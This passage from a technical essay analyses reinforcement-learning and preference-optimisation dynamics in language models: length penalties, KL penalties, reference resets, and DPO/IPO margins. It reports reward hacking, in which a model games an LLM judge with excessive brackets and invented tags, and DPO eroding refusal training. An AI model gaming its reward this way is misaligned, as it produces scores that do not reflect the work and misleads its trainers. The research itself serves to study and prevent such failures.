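In another GRPO run, some or all of the responses to the four problems the model never solved shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest this happened because short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, since a KL penalty can't start moving the policy by itself.

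Training on eight mathematics problems with PPO cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The gain came entirely from a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on each of the three mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three points. Fatemi and colleagues chose checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the figures don't show how short the responses would eventually have become.

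### Solved problems that get longer answers

Length can also change on problems that no longer produce updates. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that the model solved on every attempt at the start of a GRPO run. The advantages for these problems were zero, but the model's responses kept getting longer, on both training and test problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common in responses to both easy and hard problems.

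They argue that hard problems reward checking and backtracking, and that the habit spreads to easy problems because the same weights handle both. Dividing by length may add to this, since it weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Either way, the model's behavior on a prompt can keep changing after that prompt's reward saturates, as long as other prompts are still training the model.

In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) shortened responses without a length penalty by keeping moderately easy problems in the training data. Trainers often filter out easy problems. The remaining problems mostly need long solutions, so training on them lengthens responses in general. Dynamic sampling, which discards solved groups, could therefore make a model wordier.

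### Penalties that rank correct answers

Many trainers now add a length penalty to the reward, so correct answers to a solved problem can still receive different rewards. Suppose two correct responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and the trainer subtracts β for each token. The rewards are 1 − 100β and 1 − 1,000β. Their mean is 1 − 550β and their standard deviation is 450β, so normalizing gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any positive β. *APR* (2026) points out that, because β cancels, making the penalty weaker barely reduces the pressure toward shorter answers in an all-correct group. The long correct answer gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

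Correct responses can also get negative advantages in mixed groups. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), adding a length penalty changes a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, calculates when this happens if the shorter half of the correct responses get a reward of 1 and the longer half get 0.5. If a share p of the group is correct, the average reward is 0.75p, so the longer correct responses fall below average once p exceeds two-thirds, which takes at least 11 correct responses in a group of 16.

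So this penalty gets stronger as the model improves, the reverse of what happens with a plain right-or-wrong reward. It also has no stopping point, because some correct responses are longer than the median however short they all become. *Think Twice* avoids penalizing correct responses by raising their negative advantages to zero. Short correct responses are still reinforced, so training still favors brevity.

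Wu and colleagues discourage very long correct answers by truncating them, without adding a length term. When all 32 responses to a problem are correct, their trainer cuts off any response longer than the group's mean length plus three standard deviations, then scores it again. A response that loses its final answer scores 0, which gives it an advantage of −5.57 if the other 31 still count as correct.

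This affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it shortened answers to AIME 2024 problems from 6,879 to 5,151 tokens compared with the same recipe without it, at nearly equal accuracy (52.2% against 51.5%). Cutting at one or two standard deviations made training collapse.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* limits how long the penalty is applied during a run of more than 3,000 steps on the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The length term falls along a cosine curve from its maximum at zero tokens to its minimum at the context limit, so it puts little pressure on answers that are already short. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the term by less than 4% of its range, while going from 3,600 to 4,500 lowers it by 17%. NVIDIA also rescales advantages across the whole batch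 instead of within each group, so a tiny difference in length doesn't automatically count as much as a mistake.

The penalty switches on and off, for example on for 100 updates and then off for 500. NVIDIA argues that a constant penalty could trap the model at short lengths, whereas the long breaks let responses grow again where that improves accuracy. Accuracy kept rising over the 3,000 steps even though NVIDIA had halved the context limit. The post doesn't compare the schedule with a constant penalty, so it's unclear how much the schedule contributed to the gain.

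### Whether shortening stops in time

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems with responses of about 6,600 tokens. When trained without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%. As responses grew longer, the most common answer among many attempts kept getting more accurate, but individual attempts differed from it more often.

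Training does not automatically stop at that peak. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Within 50 steps, the model's responses to grade-school math problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The penalty was too high, so the reward (accuracy minus the total penalty) still rose from 0.147 to 0.209. Using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245, while the drop in accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

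Weaker length penalties only partly solve this. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared three penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same amount of shortening. Even a limit on response length acts as a penalty, because a response that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) trained a reasoning model with a 4,000-token context and no length reward. Responses got shorter throughout, while accuracy became unstable and gradually declined late in the run.

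A plain reward can also push response length close to zero when reasoning does little to increase the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO shrank until the model gave little more than the answer. This is the closest response length comes to Yudkowsky's free variable set to an extreme value, although a bare answer to a question about a recording is not bizarre.

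Penalizing the length of wrong answers is especially risky. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gave short correct answers a bonus with a weight of 0.3 and varied the penalty on long wrong ones. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 made reasoning and accuracy collapse by step 800. The paper concludes that whether there is a penalty matters more than how large it is. The cancellation in uniform groups could explain this, since the answers in an all-wrong group also differ only in length, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages. But one run with no penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, so rewarding brevity only in correct answers isn't reliably safe.

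Collapse can also make responses longer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewarded short correct answers but did not constrain the length of wrong ones. Training was stable until responses were about 1.6 times shorter than at the start, which took 355 steps in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 455 in one with 1.5 billion. Then accuracy fell to zero and the models repeated the same phrases until they reached the length limit. Dividing by length would favor this failure because it spreads the penalty for a longer wrong answer over more tokens. Once every response in a group is wrong and earns the same reward, GRPO has no gradient to reverse the collapse.

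## The KL penalty as the remaining force in a long run

When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, a KL penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The strength of the pull depends on the penalty's weight β, which in practice ranges from 0.0001 to above 0.1.

### The policy the penalty aims for

For a single prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) its reward and q the policy. Training maximizes

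(average reward under q) − β × KL(q, ref).

Now define another distribution,

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(q, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique best policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the same result. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, starts from the same formula.

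If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), so the success logit ends exactly 1/β above the reference model's. With β = 0.1 the shift is 10, which raises a 50% success rate to 99.995%. With β = 0.001 the shift is 1,000, and the model almost never fails.

In the two-answer problem, let z₀ be the reference model's success logit. Exact policy gradient then follows

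dz/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − β(z − z₀)).

The table shows how little a small β slows a policy that started at even odds and now succeeds 99.9% of the time.

| β | Final shift in the success logit | Reduction in the push at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

GRPO further weakens the KL penalty's effect by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that an idealized GRPO settles at a success rate p above the reference model's. Ignoring a small constant, the log-odds of success then exceed the reference model's by z − z₀ = 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), which is at least 2/β and grows as p approaches 1. In practice, with groups of eight, the reward's push near 100% success is about 2.65(1 − p) and the penalty's pull is about β(1 − p)(z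 − z₀), so the two balance at a shift of about 2.65/β.

### When every answer in a group is right

In an all-correct group, every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. Suppose the reference model succeeds half the time, the policy succeeds 99.9% of the time and β is 0.1. If the trainer computes the penalty exactly and uses a step size of 1, each all-correct group lowers the success logit by about 0.0007, while a group with one failure raises it by about 0.33. If one group in 125 has a failure, the other 124 together lower the logit by only about 0.09, so the policy still improves on average.

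Acting alone, the penalty would need about 1,500 groups to lower the success rate from 99.9% to 99%. About 30 of those groups would contain a failure, and each failure would restore the reward gradient. The reward would therefore start to oppose the penalty before the penalty could undo much of what the policy has learned.

Updates at the balance point average to zero, but the weights keep moving because all-correct groups pull the policy back a little and failures push it forward. In practice, a solved prompt rarely reaches this point. With β = 0.1 and groups of eight, the policy would fail there only about once in 300 billion responses, and both forces become negligible long before the failure rate falls that low.

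The optimum under the penalty keeps right answers in the same proportions as the reference model, because the formula multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. In the earlier example with right answers A and B, A's share of right answers at the optimum is its starting 60% for any β, whereas policy gradient without a penalty raised that share to 97%.

A weak penalty starts to restore that balance only very late. In that example, the pull back toward 60% overtakes the narrowing before the success rate reaches 99% if β is 0.1, but only between 99.9% and 99.99% if β is 0.001. After that, residual pressure makes the policy's behavior more varied while the reward barely changes.

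Real networks may not follow this path. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preserving the relative probabilities of all correct responses requires coordinated changes wherever the text can branch, while concentrating on one correct response is easy. It therefore predicts that a small β will drive real models toward a few answers. Even the exact optimum can lack variety, because if the reference model makes one correct response 1,000 times as likely as another, the optimum keeps that ratio.

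### A small penalty on a long response

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found in *Kevin* that a penalty of 0.001 mattered, although according to these calculations it should hardly matter. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to write CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel earned 0 and a correct one earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so the reward had no fixed ceiling.

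The model had always started its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it began to use variants such as "Okay Amigos". Soon afterwards it produced repetitive nonsense. Baronio and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 to keep it stable. Both slowed learning without improving stability, and the reward levelled off with the 0.001 penalty but kept rising with no penalty. Limiting the size of the gradient and dividing the loss by a constant length delayed the nonsense until about step 100. These runs were short, so they provide little evidence about what a penalty would do over thousands of steps.

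The length of the responses may explain why such a small penalty had an effect. Raising the success rate from 50% to 100% without changing anything else adds a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. But a real model also changes its wording. If the KL divergence from the reference model averages 0.05 per token over 10,000 tokens, it totals 500, and a β of 0.001 makes the penalty 0.5. An odd opening that the reference model would use once in a million responses adds only 0.014 to the penalty. The penalty can therefore slow learning in general without preventing a particular strange habit.

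The way trainers estimate the penalty may also matter. GRPO trainers commonly use ρ − log ρ − 1 for each sampled token, where ρ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. This has the right average, but if the trainer differentiates it directly, the average gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. In the two-answer problem, with p₀ as the reference model's success rate, the equation becomes

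dz/dt = p(1 − p) − β(p − p₀).

The pull no longer fades as the policy's success rate approaches 100%. Starting from 50%, the success rate now stops at 95.2% for β = 0.1 and at 99.95% for β = 0.001. Most of this stronger pull comes from rare failures, because ρ is very large for a failure that the policy has made unlikely. An all-correct group still pulls the policy back only slightly.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training runs

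NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project kept a small KL penalty through a much longer run. According to the project's technical report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five kinds of task with automatically checked answers. The data contained 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science questions, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 instruction-following prompts. Mathematics and science answers earned a reward of 0 or 1, while the other tasks gave partial credit.

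NVIDIA used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and a β of only 0.0001. It also used dynamic sampling, so solved prompts produced no updates from the penalty alone, and the penalty always acted alongside the reward. NVIDIA reports training the first version of the model for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000.

The first training run covered every task except instruction following, and its validation scores became unstable and declined toward the end. When NVIDIA simply extended this run, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other runs, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference model spiked.

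NVIDIA responded with what it calls a hard reset, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's running averages. After the first reset, training continued with the same settings, and validation scores rose again. In the third run, NVIDIA added instruction-following data and continued until the model began repeating its answers without stopping. In the next two runs, it penalized responses that failed to end properly, and progress levelled off again. NVIDIA then doubled the number of rollouts to 32 and reset twice more, after which scores improved. For the last run, it returned to 16 rollouts and doubled the context limit.

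The final model improved on the original in all five areas, including gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

The resets' contribution is hard to isolate because several of them coincided with other changes. The first reset is the best evidence because the settings stayed the same, but NVIDIA replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer's state at the same time. Clearing the optimizer was apparently not essential, since the second version of ProRL kept the optimizer's state and reset only the reference model, every 200 to 500 steps or when the KL divergence spiked or validation scores stalled.

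According to NVIDIA, the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and makes the updates smaller. This explanation makes little sense for the success logit alone at β = 0.0001, since the optimum is 10,000 above the reference. The KL term could more plausibly dominate because of how the penalty is estimated. If the policy samples a token to which the reference model gives 10,000 times as much probability, the estimate, ρ − log ρ − 1, is about 10,000. Multiplied by β, this is about 1, as much as the reward for a correct answer. The second version of ProRL instead used half the squared logarithm of ρ, which is about 42 for the same token, and capped the logarithm at 10. A few rare tokens could therefore have caused the spikes in the earlier runs, though NVIDIA did not test this.

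Resetting the reference model did not prevent a later plateau. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the 3,000-step model with the same recipe, and its average mathematics score barely moved, from 61.69 to 62.08 and then 62.02. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512 led to further gains. With more rollouts, fewer groups are all correct or all incorrect, so the plateau seems to have come at least partly from a weak reward signal, which resetting the reference model could not strengthen.

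### What a reset changes

After a reset, the penalty measures distance from the new reference model, so the policy is no longer penalized for the distance it has already moved. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows in an appendix that if training reaches the optimum in each of k stages, and each stage starts from the result of the last, the final policy is proportional to ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β). A single stage with the weaker penalty β/k would give the same policy. With right-or-wrong rewards, the success logit can therefore move another 1/β in each stage.

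A fixed reference can protect against an extreme strategy that offers only a tiny gain in reward, and repeated resets can remove that protection. Suppose that chance events outside the policy's control make honest attempts fail 0.1% of the time, while an extreme strategy always succeeds. If the reference model uses the extreme strategy 0.1% of the time and β is 0.001, the optimal policy uses it only 0.27% of the time. If each stage's optimum becomes the reference for the next, the optimal policy after ten stages uses it 96% of the time. As before, reaching these optima could take far longer than a real run.

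Resets can also make accidental changes permanent. If A's share of right answers has drifted from 60% to 83%, the penalty toward a fixed reference still pulls it back toward 60%. If the reference is reset at that point, the penalty helps keep the share at 83%. The same applies to any change in style or wording that didn't affect the reward.

The formula implies that resets should do no more than a weaker penalty would. The gradient-regularization study tested this by training models against a learned reward model to summarize Reddit posts, using a separate "gold" reward model to represent true quality. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a penalty of 0.3 with resets and a fixed penalty of 0.06 led to similar scores from the learned reward model after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference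 model helped less.

In the same task, resets raised this model's win rate against reference summaries, as scored by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models also improved substantially, while a fourth scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. On a dataset of general instructions, resets were no better overall than a fixed penalty. They raised the score by 0.5 points for one model and lowered it by 0.5 and 3.6 points for two others.

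The study attributes the benefit to what happens after the reward levels off. In each stage, the reward rose quickly and stabilized before the gradient became much smaller. As the gradient shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small random changes to the weights reduced the reward less. The learned reward model also agreed better with the gold model on the policy's responses. Stages that continued longer past the plateau generally gave better results.

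This resembles the drift toward flatter solutions under label noise, and here it seems to have improved behavior that the training reward did not measure. The link between flatness and accuracy is still uncertain because the detailed measurements come from one small model and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than text.

### Why many reasoning runs drop the penalty

A KL penalty limits how far a model can move from its starting point, which is a disadvantage if good reasoning requires large changes. It also takes extra computation, because the trainer has to run the reference model on every response. Baronio and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their final runs so the model could move freely. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it for stability.

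NVIDIA argues that dropping the KL penalty makes the most sense for base models that have not yet learned to write out their reasoning. Its starting model already reasoned coherently, and entropy fell more slowly with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001 than with no penalty.

The reliability of the reward matters too. The gradient-regularization study trained two Qwen models on grade-school math, with rewards from either a rule that checked the final answer or a language model that judged the response. It compared no regularization, a KL penalty of 0.05, and gradient regularization, which discourages large gradients and so favors flat regions directly. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

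| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's result by eight points. When it came from the judge, the penalty kept the larger model's accuracy from collapsing. Without regularization, the smaller model learned to get higher scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented tags. The comparison probably favors gradient regularization somewhat, because that method used a higher learning rate and the KL penalty's weight was not tuned for these tasks.

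A rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit in these ways than a judge, so the KL penalty is easier to drop. But Mroueh points to an earlier experiment in which a model exploited even automatically checked constraints when the penalty was weak. Dropping the penalty is therefore safest when a response can pass the check only by doing what the check's designers wanted.

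## Preference losses that have no finite optimum

To train a reward model, people or AI judges usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which response A beats response B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A score gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that A wins 88% of the time. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, with the score gap d = r(A) − r(B) as the margin, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)) when A won.

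If A wins a share s of its comparisons with B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(s/(1 − s)). This gap is about 1.4 when A wins 80% of the time and infinite when A always wins. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates this standard result for preference data.

Datasets rarely contain more than a few judgments of the same pair, so unanimous results are common even when people disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that 80% of people would prefer to another. If three people judged the pair, all three would choose that response about half the time, and the reward gap that best fits their judgments would then be infinite.

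Contradictory comparisons can keep the score gaps finite. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, no set of scores fits all three results, and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model can't remove this misfit, because the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero whatever the scores are.

### How score gaps affect the policy

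A classifier's margins can grow without changing its predicted classes, but the gaps between a reward model's scores matter more because those scores are used to train a policy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of response A over response B by e^(d/β), where d is A's score minus B's. At β = 0.2, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 150 and a gap of 2 by about 22,000. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. Without a KL penalty, doubling every gap doubles the policy gradient.

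Training a reward model for longer can widen the gaps between its scores and make the later reinforcement learning more aggressive, even if the model ranks every pair as before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt. This doesn't help here, because it leaves every gap unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as GRPO does within each group, cancels a uniform increase in scale but can't correct for some gaps having grown more than others.

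### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the KL-regularized optimum π\* and solve it for the score:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the policy q in place of the optimum π\* turns the score gap into βm, where

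m = log(q(A)/ref(A)) − log(q(B)/ref(B)).

The margin m is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response A over its rival B. The loss is log(1 + e^(−βm)), and a gradient step raises log q(A) − log q(B) with strength β × σ(−βm).

The weight σ(−βm) starts at 0.5, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.27 at m = 10, when the odds of A over B have grown 22,000-fold. It falls below 1% only at about m = 46, when the odds have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. Long responses can reach this margin through small changes to each token. If A and B each have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in A by about 12% and lower that of every token in B by about the same amount.

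If m were the only parameter, it would grow roughly like log(β²t)/β. At t = 10,000, m would be about 46 for β = 0.1 and 9 for β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps the margin smaller for a long time, but no value of β stops its growth. Even so, Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the fading weight could make the language model degenerate.

### Why certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

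The KL penalty normally gives the policy a finite optimum, but DPO has none when response A always beats response B. Azar and colleagues trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, which then requires an infinite gap d between the two scores. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(d/β). This factor is infinite for any penalty strength β, so B's probability must be zero.

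The same argument applies to training with a separate reward model, but Azar and colleagues note that reward models in practice never reach infinite gaps. Regularization and incomplete training keep the scores finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards a response for its probability of winning a comparison instead of for its log-odds. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%, but it adds less than 0.01 to the probability. The probability also can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has a finite reward to balance. For a single recorded preference, this leads to the loss

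(m − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. At τ = 0.1 the target is m = 5, and the loss pulls the margin back down if it overshoots. The table compares the best margins for a pair of responses when both methods use a KL weight of 0.1.

| Share of judges preferring A | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

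*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and IPO with a third loss, SLiC, in the form max(0, 1 − τm). Like the hinge loss for classifiers, SLiC stops increasing the margin m once it reaches a fixed value, which is 10 for τ = 0.1, and it doesn't reduce margins that are already larger.

### Where the remaining probability goes

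All three losses depend only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged. They argue that neither method really keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B 40% each and a third response, C, 20%. A policy with 79.5% on A, 0.5% on B and 20% on C meets IPO's target of 5, and so does one with 1% on A, almost nothing on B and 99% on C.

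Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but the proof assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference model could give. If C also appeared in comparisons, its ratio to A and B would be fixed too. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) describes IPO's regularizer as the variance of the log-ratio between the two models over sampled responses. That variance does not include responses that nobody sampled. With one or two pairs per prompt, nearly all possible responses are missing from the comparisons, as C is, so the objection holds for real datasets.

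Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. A policy then minimizes the loss if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones more than zero. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on text that never appeared in the training data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches these optima, but not which policies are optimal.

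Training may not find a bad optimum even when one exists. If every response has its own logit, a DPO step on one pair raises the logit of the preferred response A, lowers that of the rejected response B by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged, so A's probability always rises. This isn't guaranteed in language models, because their responses share weights.

Training a model to prefer one word over another can raise the logit of a third word with the opposite meaning. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, and the model computes each word's logit by multiplying them by two fixed numbers for that word and adding the results. The fixed numbers are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between their fixed numbers, (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the state lowers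 the logit of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2, while the logit of "No" doesn't change.

If the model starts with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, then by m = 5 "No" has fallen to 11% and "Yes" has risen to 89%. IPO would stop there, but DPO with β = 0.1 would still have a weight of 0.38 and would keep increasing m. "Yes" rises because the two words in the preference pair share a negative meaning, which cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder happens to favor "Yes".

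### Preferred answers that become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same effect in real language models and called it likelihood displacement. Each model had to answer in one word whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word.

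Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes". Both drops are the largest seen during training, averaged over ten runs. IPO gave similar results, as the small example would suggest.

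In the reported cases, these models gave the preferred word a probability of at least 65% before DPO began, so they already ranked the pair correctly. Training had little left to improve in the choice between the two words, yet the remaining training pressure changed the model's answer.

The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and the researchers labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to favor one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

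To predict which pairs cause this, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each response and score how strongly the two sums overlap, relative to the size of the preferred response's sum. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training on the pairs with the highest scores made preferred responses much less likely, while training on those with the lowest scores made them more likely. DPO therefore doesn't always make preferred responses less likely. Razin and colleagues also think the drop may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models.

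Fisch and colleagues prove a stranger result for a simple model that chooses each word independently of the others. When the preferred and rejected responses are similar, DPO moves probability toward text that keeps repeating the word that the preferred response uses most often relative to the rejected one. This is close to the extremes in Yudkowsky's examples, and it happens without a planner. Real language models take word order into account, so the proof doesn't show that they would do the same.

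### Margins with a finite optimum can also mislead

Besides pushing margins toward infinity, DPO can make a policy worse when the model can't represent every possible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the responses' logits are θ, −θ and 0. The model can therefore make the first response more likely only by making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

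Nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their true reward gap is 1, so with β = 1 DPO settles at θ = 1. If all responses start with equal probability, training lowers the best response's probability from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. This happens even though the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited and the optimum is finite. The decline comes from shared parameters and uneven data, so stopping the growth of the margin would not fix it.

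Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee add extra variables to the loss so it can fit the comparisons without distorting the policy. In their tests, language models trained with this loss matched held-out human preferences more often than models trained with DPO.

### What can stop the margin

Stopping training early limits every margin, including those with no finite optimum. In the example with "No" and "Never", stopping at m = 1 would leave "No" at 85%. But all the pairs in a dataset train the same model, and Fisch and colleagues point out that no single stopping time suits them all. When a pair's two answers are similar, the preferred one may already be losing probability while the model still has much to learn from pairs whose answers differ more.

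With a target probability of 95%, as in the classifier example, label smoothing gives DPO a finite optimal margin of 2.9/β, or about 29 for β = 0.1. This is still far beyond the point where "Yes" takes over in the example. To bring the margin down to IPO's target margin of 5, the trainer would have to lower the target probability to 62% or use a larger β.

Noisy labels make the best margin finite only if the noise shows up as disagreement about the same pair. For example, the best margin is finite when several judges split 80 to 20. But if only one judge labels a pair and gets it wrong, a large enough model can memorize the mistake and keep widening the margin in the wrong direction. More passes over the dataset don't help, because the mistake is the same on every pass. The label-noise experiments on classifiers were different because the trainer drew new random errors at each step.

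*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that estimates how uncertain each preference is and reduces the margins accordingly. In a test on Qwen3-8B with sets of six ranked responses, the method left ranking accuracy almost unchanged. The model picked the preferred response of a pair 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its uncertainty estimates improved slightly, as the sets of plausible rankings needed to reach a given level of reliability were 2.8% smaller.

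None of these methods controls which responses receive the remaining probability. Razin and colleagues got the best results by training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, which raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy's margins to match the finite score gaps of a separate reward model, which restores the protection that DPO removed. They also add a KL penalty with the two distributions swapped, which averages over the reference model's responses. This penalty becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model often gives. In the example with A, B and C, the penalty is 1.5 for the policy that favors A and 4.6 for the one that puts 99% of its probability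 on C, although their IPO losses are equal.

Another approach is to collect new comparisons from the current policy during training. If C becomes common, it starts to appear in these comparisons and can lose them. Calandriello and colleagues prove that IPO trained this way follows, on average, the gradient of an objective with an ordinary KL penalty, which covers the whole distribution.

That result assumes a fixed reference model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze repeated rounds of IPO in which the latest policy supplies new responses and influences the next reference model. For some settings, they prove that the policy collapses onto a few responses when preferences are consistent, or oscillates when preferences form a cycle. They find similar behavior for DPO. If one of two responses is always preferred and the latest policy fully replaces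 the reference model after each round, IPO at τ = 0.1 adds 5 to the margin each round. After ten rounds, the margin relative to the original model is 50, slightly above the point where DPO's weight falls below 1%.

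## Style and length under a learned reward score

A reward model, trained on comparisons like those in the previous section, can give a response any score, not just 0 or 1. Two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score, so groups of rollouts can keep producing updates long after their answers stop differing in quality.

### Four nearly equal scores

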